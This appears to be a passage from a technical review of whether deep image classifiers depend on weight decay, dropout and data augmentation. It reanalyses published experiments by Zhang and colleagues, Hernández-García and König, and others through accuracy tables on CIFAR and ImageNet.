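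| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

With the true labels, every network reached at least 99.8% on its training images, whether or not the regularisers were on.

Cropping raised accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points. Weight decay had a much smaller effect. In the small Inception, it lowered accuracy by 0.26 points with cropping and raised it by 0.28 without, and chance alone would produce differences of that size between single runs. Weight decay added 1.3 to 1.6 points in AlexNet, which fits Zhang and colleagues' statement that both techniques improve generalisation, but their table doesn't show that weight decay helps Inception.

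Removing batch normalisation lowered the small Inception's test accuracy by 3.0 points with weight decay and 3.75 without. Zhang and colleagues treat this removal as a test of implicit regularisation, but it also changes the architecture. They list no separate learning rate for the altered network, so some of the loss may again come from an unsuitable setting. They saw no potential benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

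### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation may help control generalisation error but is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. They define generalisation error as the difference between training and test error.

The case against sufficiency comes from the random labels. Random labels give the network nothing to learn that would carry over to new images, so test accuracy has to stay at chance. If a regulariser confined the network to simple patterns, training accuracy would be low too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out this reasoning. But Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random ImageNet labels without regularisers, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout, so the regularisers reduced memorisation only slightly.

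The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. Weight decay did prevent memorisation in that network. A large enough λ would presumably do the same in any network by holding the weights near zero, so the result is about regularisers at ordinary strengths. The random-label runs on ImageNet had augmentation off throughout, so they don't test the complete training recipe.

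Whether the regularisers are necessary depends on what counts as generalising. With all three turned off, Inception V3 still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, in a task where guessing gets 0.1%. By that standard, they aren't necessary. But generalisation error, as the paper defines it, rose from 14 percentage points to 40. The commentary printed with the paper's 2021 republication, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, goes further, claiming that "no significant overfitting happens" without regularisers. That is hard to reconcile with the network's 99.5% accuracy on its training images and 60% on new ones.

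When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they kept the conclusion in the same words. They added a survey of later research, including work on how the training algorithm itself acts as a regulariser, but no new experiments in which they removed regularisers and retuned the settings. They wrote that a full mathematical account was still out of reach.

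Later critics have mostly disputed the theory rather than the accuracies. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that understanding these networks never required rethinking generalisation. On this view, a model that can fit anything can still generalise if it is biased towards some solutions over others, and simple linear models behave the same way. A current theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), accepts the random-label result but concludes only that the range of functions a network can represent doesn't explain generalisation on its own.

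### Would Inception's lead have survived?

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues removed the regularisers from only one network. Their experiment therefore shows whether that network still generalises without them, but not whether it still outperforms rival networks.

Without regularisers, Inception V3 had a top-5 accuracy of 80.38%, not far below the 2012 ImageNet winner's 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that "bigger gains can be achieved by simply changing the model architecture". Their numbers don't support that conclusion. Fully regularised, Inception V3 was 10.3 points ahead of the 2012 winner, but its regularisers added 13.5 points. Zhang and colleagues count data augmentation as a regulariser. If they didn't, their claim would hold, because dropout and weight decay together added only 3.5 points.

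Most of Inception V3's rivals were much closer to it in accuracy than that. The next table compares single-crop top-1 accuracies from the Inception V3 paper and two later papers, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) and *Xception* (2016).

| Rival | Its accuracy | Inception V3 in the same paper | Inception V3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 71.0 | 78.8 | 7.8 |
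| VGG-16 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 6.7 |
| BN-Inception | 74.8 | 78.8 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 1.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v1 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 0.1 |
| Xception | 79.0 | 78.2 | −0.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 80.0 | 78.8 | −1.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.1 | 78.8 | −1.3 |

Reported accuracies for Inception V3 itself differ by as much as these gaps. Zhang and colleagues got 77.84%, while Alemi (2016), in *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow*, reported 78.0% for the version Google released. The 78.8% figure was measured without about 1,700 of the validation images, and omitting them raises accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

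The 18 points that Inception V3 lost are twice the distance from the bottom of the table to the top. Even the 4.9 points for dropout and weight decay are four times its lead over ResNet-152. That doesn't mean the lead came from regularisation, because ResNet-152 would have lost accuracy too:

lead without regularisers = lead with them − (loss of Inception V3 − loss of its rival)

The 1.2-point lead would stay the same if both networks lost 18 points, but it would disappear if ResNet-152 lost only 16.8. The order of the two could therefore depend on a 7% difference in how much they lose.

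Differences of that size are quite plausible. Zhang and colleagues also trained several networks on CIFAR-10 without regularisers. The small Inception lost 3.3 points of accuracy and AlexNet lost 5.15, so Inception lost about a third less, and its lead over AlexNet grew from 7.8 points to 9.7. The perceptrons stayed more than 20 points behind AlexNet. This is decent evidence that big differences between architectures don't come from weight decay or cropping. It is little help in comparing close rivals, though, and none of these networks was near a record, since an automatic search had already reached 93.6% on CIFAR-10 in 2015.

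Regularisation also changed the small Inception's narrower lead over a simpler model. The researchers passed the CIFAR-10 images through 32,000 random, untrained filters and fitted a simple model to the output. Without augmentation, this model reached 83% accuracy, or 85% with an L2 penalty. The small Inception, also without augmentation, was about 3 points ahead when neither model was regularised and 1 point ahead when both were.

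The Inception V3 paper breaks down the network's 4.0-point gain over BN-Inception by adding one change at a time. Changes to the main layers contributed 3.0 points, batch normalisation in the auxiliary classifier 0.4, and a different optimiser and label smoothing 0.3 each. Computation per image also rose by a factor of 2.4. By this breakdown, most of the gain came from architecture, but the paper gives no result for BN-Inception with the new optimiser and label smoothing.

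Xception comes closest to testing whether a small lead depends on tuned regularisation. It has almost as many weights as Inception V3 and beat it by 0.8 points, using an optimiser and learning-rate schedule tuned for Inception V3 but a different weight decay. Inception V3's carefully tuned value of 0.00004 was "quite suboptimal" for Xception, which used 0.00001 instead, chosen without an extensive search. The paper doesn't report Xception's accuracy at 0.00004, so we can't tell whether its lead would have survived a shared weight decay.

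The paper also compared the two networks on JFT, an internal Google dataset of more than 350 million images. Xception's advantage was larger there, at 4 to 5% in relative terms on a different measure of accuracy. The paper suggests that Inception V3's design may be over-fitted to ImageNet, whereas neither network was tuned for JFT. Weight decay might also explain the larger gap. Both networks kept their ImageNet weight decay on JFT, and Inception V3's was four times Xception's. If the best weight decay falls as the dataset grows, as it did in the language-model experiments, Inception V3's may have been much too strong for JFT.

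## All-CNN, Wide ResNet and DenseNet retrained without weight decay and dropout

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Hernández-García and König kept data augmentation when they switched off the regularisers. They retrained three architectures that had set records a few years earlier, with and without weight decay and dropout, and found that accuracy changed little as long as they augmented the training images. They conclude that weight decay and dropout "can be safely replaced by data augmentation".

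If they are right, these records never depended much on tuned regularisers. Their individual results support part of the claim. Augmentation raised accuracy more than weight decay and dropout did, and the regularisers usually added little when augmentation was used. The stronger claim, that networks do slightly better without regularisers, depends on ImageNet runs in which the regularisers were untuned and on averages that appear to contain a mistake.

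### Three networks and their published regularisers

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced All-CNN, which is built almost entirely from convolutional layers, without the pooling layers that other networks used to shrink the image along the way. The CIFAR version has about 1.3 million weights. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) described residual networks that are shallower but much wider. The 28-layer version, at ten times the usual width, has 36.5 million weights. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The version in this experiment has about 100 layers but only 0.8 million weights.

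The original papers give these regularisers:

| Network and dataset | Weight decay (λ) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR | 0.001 | 20% of the input, 50% after each layer that shrinks the image |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 0.0005 | 50% in one late layer |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR | 0.0005 | 30% inside each residual block |
| DenseNet, CIFAR | 0.0001 | 20% after most layers, but only without augmentation |

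Huang and colleagues trained DenseNet without dropout on augmented images, and the journal version of their paper, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), gives the same settings. Weight decay was therefore the only one of the two regularisers to remove from the published recipe for those images. Hernández-García and König say they followed the original papers, but they don't list the values they used for DenseNet.

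The published settings were also less finely tuned than one might expect. Springenberg and colleagues tried four learning rates for each CIFAR-10 model, with the regularisers already on, and warned that a more thorough search could improve all their results. They reused the chosen settings unchanged on CIFAR-100. Zagoruyko and Komodakis chose their dropout rate by cross-validation, testing candidate rates on held-out training images.

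Hernández-García and König trained All-CNN and Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and DenseNet on the two CIFAR datasets. They trained each of these eight combinations with no augmentation, with light augmentation (mirroring and small shifts) and with a heavier scheme that included slanting, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and rescaling of up to 15%. They deliberately did not optimise the heavier scheme.

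They kept the published learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths where the original papers gave them, and did not retune these settings after removing the regularisers. They ran each configuration only once. Even so, the full project, which included runs with less data and other network depths, took more than 3,000 hours on one graphics card. Searching for new settings for each unregularised network would have multiplied that time.

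### Accuracy with and without the regularisers

Hernández-García and König list full results for All-CNN and Wide ResNet, but show DenseNet's accuracies only in charts. Each cell below gives top-1 accuracy with both regularisers, top-1 accuracy with neither, and the change in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | No augmentation | Light augmentation | Heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
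| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.04 → 84.53 (−5.51) | 93.26 → 93.26 (0.00) | 93.08 → 93.55 (+0.47) |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 66.50 → 57.99 (−8.51) | 70.85 → 69.26 (−1.59) | 70.59 → 71.25 (+0.66) |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 58.09 → 56.53 (−1.56) | 63.35 → 63.79 (+0.44) | 60.15 → 61.37 (+1.22) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.44 → 89.56 (−1.88) | 95.01 → 94.71 (−0.30) | 95.60 → 95.47 (−0.13) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.67 → 68.16 (−3.51) | 77.58 → 77.08 (−0.50) | 76.96 → 77.30 (+0.34) |
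| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | 54.67 → 61.29 (+6.62) | 68.84 → 69.80 (+0.96) | 66.82 → 69.30 (+2.48) |

In all six rows, light augmentation alone beat weight decay and dropout without augmentation, by 2.8 to 15.1 points. This is the study's most secure result, because the differences are far too large to be due to chance and the frozen settings can't have favoured the networks without regularisers.

The regularisers also mattered much less with augmentation. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 8.5 points on unaugmented CIFAR images, but by at most 1.59 points with light augmentation. Two runs of the same recipe on CIFAR-10 can easily differ by 0.3 points, so Wide ResNet's small drops there may be due to chance.

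On CIFAR, there is little sign that removing weight decay and dropout improves accuracy. Across the eight augmented CIFAR comparisons in the table, accuracy fell by an average of 0.13 points. It fell by 0.60 points with light augmentation, the kind used in the original recipes, and rose by 0.34 with heavier augmentation. Across the four augmented ImageNet comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 1.28 points.

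The All-CNN results on CIFAR-100 only partly support Hernández-García and König's argument that regularisers do badly on datasets they haven't been tuned for. In the table, the untuned regularisers add 1.59 points with light augmentation and lose 0.66 with the heavier scheme. Yet in an earlier paper, *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?* (2018), they cite this case for their argument, saying that the unregularised models are "clearly superior".

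### The published averages

Hernández-García and König summarise their results as relative gains over the bare network, the one with neither augmentation nor regularisers. For ImageNet they use top-5 accuracy. These are the averages:

| Augmentation | No regularisers | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 3.02% |
| Light | 8.46% | 7.88% |
| Heavier | 8.68% | 7.92% |

In the paper's main comparison, which averages over the two kinds of augmentation, the gain was 8.57% with augmentation alone and 7.90% with the regularisers added. The paper also reports that, with light augmentation, removing the regularisers improved accuracy in four of the eight cases.

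The 3.02% average excludes one run, Wide ResNet on unaugmented ImageNet, which did worse with its regularisers than without them, by 6.22% on this relative scale. Including that run would lower the average to about 1.9%, so the omission makes the regularisers look better. It doesn't affect the main comparison, which covers only augmented runs.

A second problem does affect the main comparison. Hernández-García and König trained All-CNN both with and without batch normalisation, but their CIFAR-100 averages seem to be based on comparing a regularised network without batch normalisation to an unregularised network with it.

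The clearest sign of this is in their separate experiment on network depth. With light augmentation on CIFAR-100, they measure changes in the regularised network from its accuracy without batch normalisation (65.57%), but changes in the unregularised network from its accuracy with batch normalisation (69.26%).

The spread of the published gains also supports this. With batch normalisation, the regularisers alone raised All-CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.99% to 66.50%, a relative gain of 12.8%. The published average of 3.02% covers seven gains with a standard deviation of 1.65. Seven numbers with that mean and standard deviation can't include a value above about 7.1%, so 12.8% can't be one of them. If 66.50% were replaced with 60.54%, the accuracy from the network without batch normalisation, the gain would be 4.2%.

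Using the figures with batch normalisation throughout raises the regularised average from 7.90% to about 8.5%, almost level with the 8.57% for augmentation alone. With light augmentation, the regularised networks are slightly ahead, at 8.7% against 8.46%. The mix-up of figures would also explain one of the four reported improvements, because it turns All-CNN's 1.59-point loss on CIFAR-100 into a 3.69-point gain.

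Hernández-García later tested the average difference between matched pairs of networks, one with regularisers and one without, using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results with replacement. The networks without regularisers did better on average, with a P value of 0.022, meaning that a result this strong would be unlikely if the true average difference were zero.

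This is weaker evidence than the P value suggests. The unregularised network did better in only nine of 16 augmented comparisons, and 16 coin flips would produce nine or more heads about 40% of the time. The result therefore depends on the size of a few gains, and one of the largest comes from the apparent mix-up on CIFAR-100. Correcting it shrinks the average difference from 0.67 to about 0.1 percentage points on the relative scale, which would probably no longer be statistically significant. The bootstrap also treats the comparisons as independent, although they share three architectures and three datasets.

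All-CNN and Wide ResNet account for seven of the nine improvements, assuming that top-5 accuracy on ImageNet moved in the same direction as top-1. DenseNet therefore improved in at most two of its four augmented comparisons, or at most one if the mix-up produced an eighth improvement.

### Replications and published accuracies

An experiment on whether a state-of-the-art result depends on its regularisers should start by reproducing that result. The next table compares the published accuracies on augmented images with those of the regularised replications under light augmentation.

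| Network and dataset | Published | Replication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 92.75 | 91.97 | −0.78 |
| All-CNN without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 66.29 | 65.57 | −0.72 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.11 | 95.01 | −1.10 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.15 | 77.58 | −3.57 |

Wide ResNet's 3.57-point shortfall on CIFAR-100 is about seven times the 0.50 points it lost without weight decay and dropout. Something in the replication clearly differed from the original recipe and mattered more than the regularisers seemed to. Zagoruyko and Komodakis standardised the colour values and cropped from images with reflected borders, while Hernández-García and König only scaled the values to between 0 and 1 and shifted the images. This difference in image preparation seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, particularly since the replication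 averaged each prediction over ten altered copies of the test image, which should have helped slightly.

Weight decay may have contributed to the gap. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that lowering it caused "a significant drop in accuracy", though they gave no figures. In the replication, removing weight decay and keeping dropout lowered Wide ResNet's accuracy by only 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. The effect of dropout was much closer to the original. In the original paper, which used weight decay and took the median of five runs, dropout added 0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100. In the replication, it added 0.05 and 0.34 points without weight decay.

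Weight decay may have had no effect in some of the runs. Hernández-García and König also trained a Wide ResNet with almost all its batch normalisation removed and measured the overall size of the weights after training. In each of the six pairs of networks trained with dropout, the weight sizes with and without weight decay matched to within 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with light augmentation, for example, both were 123.9.

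That is very hard to explain if λ was really 0.0005. Even in plain SGD, weight decay of that strength would by itself shrink the weights to about a third of their size in the first 60 of the 200 passes through the data. In the versions with batch normalisation, weight decay did reduce the size of the weights, from 160.6 to 106.1, so the problem may be limited to the networks without batch normalisation. In those, removing "both" regularisers raised accuracy by 0.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 on CIFAR-100 with light augmentation, but these gains probably come from removing dropout alone.

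DenseNet's published accuracies with augmentation were 95.49% on CIFAR-10 and 77.73% on CIFAR-100. Hernández-García and König give no exact figures to compare with these. They also cut the learning rate for the second time after 200 passes, slightly earlier than Huang and colleagues, who did so after 225.

### All-CNN without batch normalisation

The original All-CNN had no batch normalisation. Hernández-García and König added it to their main version, which beat the published accuracies by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points on CIFAR-100. This change made it a new architecture, but its regularisers were still the ones chosen for the original.

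These are the results for the original architecture, again with both regularisers and then with neither:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.35 → 71.98 (−16.37) | 60.54 → 39.03 (−21.51) |
| Light | 91.97 → 90.10 (−1.87) | 65.57 → 63.00 (−2.57) |
| Heavier | 92.44 → 91.48 (−0.96) | 68.62 → 71.46 (+2.84) |

With the light augmentation used in the published recipe, removing weight decay and dropout lowered All-CNN's accuracy by about two points on each dataset. That is more than its original lead over the best earlier results with similar augmentation, which was 0.72 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100. But All-CNN's rivals, like those of Inception V3, might have lost just as much without their own regularisers.

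Without augmentation, removing weight decay and dropout lowered the original All-CNN's accuracy by 16 to 22 points, compared with 6 to 9 for the version with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation therefore made up for a good part of the missing regularisation. The claim that augmentation can replace weight decay and dropout is safest for networks that also have batch normalisation, which include Wide ResNet and DenseNet but not the original All-CNN. The 2.84-point gain with heavier augmentation on CIFAR-100 is an exception, but each configuration was run only once, so it is hard to tell how reliable that gain is.

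Removing weight decay but keeping dropout gave a stranger result. All-CNN with batch normalisation and light augmentation scored 93.26% on CIFAR-10 with both regularisers, 93.26% with neither, and 77.20% with dropout alone. Without batch normalisation, dropout alone gave an ordinary 92.01%. Hernández-García and König suggest that the dropout settings needed readjusting after they changed the architecture. This is plausible, but the same setup reached 69.71% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the network with neither regulariser. A failed run could also be part of the explanation, and repeating it with a few seeds would have helped to show whether it was.

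### The ImageNet runs

Removing weight decay and dropout improved results in every ImageNet comparison with data augmentation in the table, but these runs differed most from published training setups. Hernández-García and König shrank the photographs to 150 by 200 pixels and took 128-by-128 crops, which have about a third as many pixels as the 224-by-224 crops in the All-CNN paper.

The 28-layer Wide ResNet had no published ImageNet recipe. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used it on CIFAR, and their ImageNet results came from other wide networks, the best of which reached 78.1%. Hernández-García and König trained the 28-layer network on ImageNet for 20 passes through the data, and it reached 68.84% with regularisers and 69.80% without. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's paper, an ordinary 18-layer residual network with a third as many weights had scored 69.6% on larger images.

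The regularisers came from CIFAR as well. Hernández-García and König list one set of strengths for each network, and for Wide ResNet they use a weight decay of 0.0005 and 30% dropout on every dataset. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of that strength would by itself shrink a weight to 37% of its size in 20,000 steps of plain SGD. That many steps is about 51 passes through the data on CIFAR, with 128 images per batch, but half a pass on ImageNet, with 32 images per batch.

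The original ResNet-50 recipe for ImageNet takes about 20 passes to produce the same shrinkage. By this measure, Wide ResNet's weight decay was about 40 times too fast. The best decay time may vary between networks, but probably not by that much. Dropout could have lowered accuracy further, since it usually requires longer training and this training was short. The 6.62-point drop in accuracy from the regularisers on unaugmented images is therefore unsurprising.

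All-CNN's ImageNet runs were closer to the original in length, at 25 passes through the data compared with about 22. But if Hernández-García and König used the strengths they list, its weight decay was twice the published ImageNet value and its dropout affected more of the network. The ImageNet results are good evidence that badly chosen regularisers do harm, but much weaker evidence about regularisers tuned for the task.

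### Did the frozen settings favour the regularised networks?

Hernández-García and König argue that the frozen settings strengthen their case, because the unregularised networks did well despite them. By this argument, a tie under frozen settings counts in favour of removing the regularisers. In their 2018 paper, they mention that a higher learning rate did better when both the regularisers and augmentation were off, but they give no figures.

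The argument is sound if the regularised networks performed as well as they could, but some clearly didn't. The regularised Wide ResNet fell 3.57 points short of its published accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it had plenty of room to improve. On ImageNet, nobody had tuned its regularisers. Only a new hyperparameter search for both the regularised and unregularised versions could show which would gain more.

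Under the heavier augmentation scheme, removing the regularisers improved accuracy in five of the six comparisons in the table, compared with two under light augmentation. One explanation is that heavier augmentation provided more of the regularisation that weight decay and dropout would otherwise supply. Another is that the published strengths were too high for the more varied images, and that weaker regularisation would have worked better than none. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested each regulariser only at its published strength or not at all.

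In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), Hernández-García and König find that removing weight decay and dropout helps more when they change the amount of data or the depth of All-CNN, again without adjusting the regularisers to suit.

### The order of the networks

The study's results can also be used to compare All-CNN and Wide ResNet with and without regularisers, which Hernández-García and König don't do. This comparison more directly addresses how much of an architectural gain depends on regularisers. The figures below give Wide ResNet's lead over All-CNN with batch normalisation, in percentage points.

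| Dataset | Augmentation | Lead with regularisers | Lead without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1.40 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Light | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavier | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 5.17 | 10.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Light | 6.73 | 7.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Heavier | 6.37 | 6.05 |
| ImageNet | None | −3.42 | 4.76 |
| ImageNet | Light | 5.49 | 6.01 |
| ImageNet | Heavier | 6.67 | 7.93 |

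With augmentation, Wide ResNet stayed ahead of All-CNN throughout, and removing weight decay and dropout never changed its lead by more than about 1.3 points, so its advantage doesn't come from those regularisers. However, Wide ResNet has 28 times as many weights as All-CNN on CIFAR.

Removing the regularisers changed the ranking of the architectures only on ImageNet without augmentation, where Wide ResNet was 3.42 points behind All-CNN with them and 4.76 points ahead without them. An experimenter who used the CIFAR regularisers on ImageNet and skipped augmentation would have picked the wrong architecture.

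The effect of regularisers on rankings is harder to judge when networks have similar accuracy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported that Wide ResNet, without dropout, beat a 1,001-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 by 3.46 points. The ResNet scored 77.29%. When Hernández-García and König retrained Wide ResNet, it scored 77.58% with its regularisers and 77.08% without them, just above and just below the ResNet's published accuracy. These results don't show that the regularisers determined which network was more accurate, because even with them the retrained Wide ResNet fell short of its published accuracy by nearly the whole 3.46 points, and the ResNet wasn't retrained.

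### Effects on individual classes

Replacing weight decay with stronger augmentation might raise accuracy on some classes and lower it on others, even if the average stays the same. Hernández-García and König report only averages, but Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) looked at each ImageNet class separately in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*.

They trained ResNet-50 with random crops, a form of augmentation that takes part of each image and enlarges it to full size. They varied the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep, from 100% down to 8%, and averaged 20 runs at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy for some classes. Accuracy for "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and for "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

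Balestriero and colleagues explain this by how much identifying information remains in a crop. Some objects are still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others become unclear when half of it is missing. A crop without the identifying part keeps the original label, so the network learns from examples that are effectively mislabelled.

Weight decay also helped some classes and hurt others, and this explanation can't account for that because weight decay doesn't alter the images. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a regulariser raises accuracy. The table gives the share of ImageNet classes for which they rejected that hypothesis at 95% confidence. The share shrank when they required more confidence, so these seem to be classes with evidence of harm, not just classes without a clear gain.

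| Network | Random crops | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.5% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 17.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.1% | 78.8% |
| Vision transformer | 1.0% | – |

In the two networks tested with both, weight decay harmed far more classes than random crops did, which supports replacing weight decay with augmentation. But the share of classes it harmed in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, was so high (78.8%) that the strength tested may have been wrong for that network, which would harm most classes at once.

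Augmentation isn't a completely safe replacement either. Hernández-García and König argue that the right augmentation depends mainly on the kind of data, so one scheme can serve many networks. Balestriero and colleagues' results suggest that the right augmentation also depends on the class. They used random crops only for the classes that benefited, but the other classes lost accuracy anyway. The harm can also carry over to new tasks. When they reused a ResNet-50 trained with random crops to identify species in wildlife photographs, accuracy for one species was 30%, compared with 70% for a network trained without crops.

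Their crops were much more drastic than the 10% shifts in Hernández-García and König's light scheme, so the light scheme probably did less harm to single classes. Some of the harm also comes from ImageNet's labels. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Balestriero co-wrote, scored ResNet-50 against corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. Under the strongest cropping, the 50 worst-affected classes lost about 5 points on average with the original labels, but only about 1 point with the corrected ones. "Barn spider" had its highest accuracy with the strongest cropping.

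On the corrected labels, 37 classes still fell more than 4 points below their best accuracy, compared with 83 on the original labels. Kirichenko and colleagues traced some of these drops to confusion between related classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so a network that learns to label such crops "car" will mislabel pictures of wheels.

This also explains why Balestriero and colleagues' remedy failed. They weakened the augmentation for classes like "wheel", but the misleading crops came from classes like "car". Kirichenko and colleagues weakened it for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, and accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5%. They analysed only augmentation, but the harm from weight decay may also look smaller on corrected labels.

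## Changing the network or the data while the regularisers stay fixed

In the second half of their study, Hernández-García and König kept weight decay and dropout at their published strengths and changed either the depth of All-CNN or the number of training images. The regularised networks often performed much worse after these changes than the unregularised ones, in one case by more than 21 points. Hernández-García and König consider this a drawback of regularisers in general, because weight decay and dropout must be retuned for every new setting.

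Their results show that regulariser strengths can fail to carry over to a new network or dataset, but not that retuned regularisers would fail too. Researchers who retuned weight decay on small datasets found that it helped a great deal.

### A deeper and a shallower All-CNN

The shallower All-CNN has three fewer layers than the original and 374,000 weights, while the deeper one has three more layers and 2.4 million weights. Both include batch normalisation and kept the original learning rate and training length. Each cell gives accuracy with both regularisers, accuracy with neither, and the change in percentage points.

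| Version and dataset | No augmentation | Light augmentation | Heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower, CIFAR-10 | 76.45 → 85.22 (+8.77) | 82.02 → 90.02 (+8.00) | 86.66 → 90.34 (+3.68) |
| Deeper, CIFAR-10 | 86.26 → 83.30 (−2.96) | 85.04 → 93.46 (+8.42) | 88.46 → 94.19 (+5.73) |
| Shallower, CIFAR-100 | 51.31 → 58.95 (+7.64) | 56.81 → 65.51 (+8.70) | 58.64 → 65.87 (+7.23) |
| Deeper, CIFAR-100 | 49.06 → 54.22 (+5.16) | 52.03 → 72.16 (+20.13) | 51.78 → 73.30 (+21.52) |

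The unregularised network did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by a much larger margin than chance could explain. At the original depth, removing the regularisers had changed accuracy by less than two points whenever the images were augmented.

The regularisers also determined whether extra depth improved accuracy. With light augmentation on CIFAR-100, adding three layers lowered the regularised network's accuracy from 70.85% to 52.03% but raised the unregularised network's from 69.26% to 72.16%. An experimenter who tested the deeper network with the existing recipe would have rejected it, although it was the better architecture. A version shallower than the original beat the deeper one by 4.78 points with regularisers but trailed it by 6.65 points without them.

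The paper understates how much accuracy the regularised networks lost on CIFAR-100, because it seems to measure their losses from the original All-CNN without batch normalisation. With light augmentation, it lists losses of 8.76 points for the shallower network and 13.54 for the deeper one. The losses are 14.04 and 18.82 points when measured from the version with batch normalisation. In the full-data averages, the same mix-up made the regularisers look worse rather than better.

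It isn't clear why the regularised networks did so badly. Hernández-García and König suspected that the amount of regularisation was wrong for the new depths. They compared the overall size of the trained weights, but the comparison didn't fully explain the differences. In eight of the 12 pairs, the regularised network had the larger weights. Too much weight decay would have made them smaller, so it probably didn't cause the poor results.

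Dropout is a likelier cause. All-CNN's recipe applies 50% dropout after every layer that shrinks the image. The original network has two such layers, the deeper network has three, and the shallower network has one. If Hernández-García and König followed that rule, the deeper network had more dropout than the original and the shallower network had less. Yet the shallower network still lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 with light augmentation. Dropout may instead have combined badly with batch normalisation, which the original All-CNN lacked. At the original depth, a run with dropout alone had already fallen to 77.20%. Training the deeper and shallower networks with one regulariser at a time would have helped to settle this.

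### Training on less data

In the reduced-data runs, Hernández-García and König trained All-CNN and Wide ResNet on random subsets of CIFAR and tested them on the usual 10,000 images. The cells use the same format as before.

| Data, network and dataset | No augmentation | Light augmentation | Heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 85.88 → 78.61 (−7.27) | 90.30 → 90.21 (−0.09) | 90.09 → 90.76 (+0.67) |
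| 50%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.96 → 85.56 (−1.40) | 92.65 → 91.87 (−0.78) | 92.86 → 92.77 (−0.09) |
| 50%, All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 58.24 → 48.62 (−9.62) | 61.03 → 62.83 (+1.80) | 63.25 → 64.41 (+1.16) |
| 50%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 63.60 → 60.64 (−2.96) | 70.83 → 69.97 (−0.86) | 70.33 → 70.72 (+0.39) |
| 10%, All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 67.19 → 60.97 (−6.22) | 76.03 → 78.29 (+2.26) | 78.69 → 79.87 (+1.18) |
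| 10%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.73 → 60.39 (−10.34) | 76.00 → 79.19 (+3.19) | 78.10 → 80.29 (+2.19) |
| 10%, All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 33.77 → 26.05 (−7.72) | 38.51 → 37.84 (−0.67) | 38.34 → 39.85 (+1.51) |
| 10%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 34.11 → 23.65 (−10.46) | 36.65 → 39.24 (+2.59) | 38.93 → 41.44 (+2.51) |
| 1%, All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 27.53 → 38.89 (+11.36) | 37.18 → 44.35 (+7.17) | 42.73 → 47.60 (+4.87) |
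| 1%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.45 → 38.63 (+5.18) | 34.13 → 43.84 (+9.71) | 41.02 → 47.14 (+6.12) |
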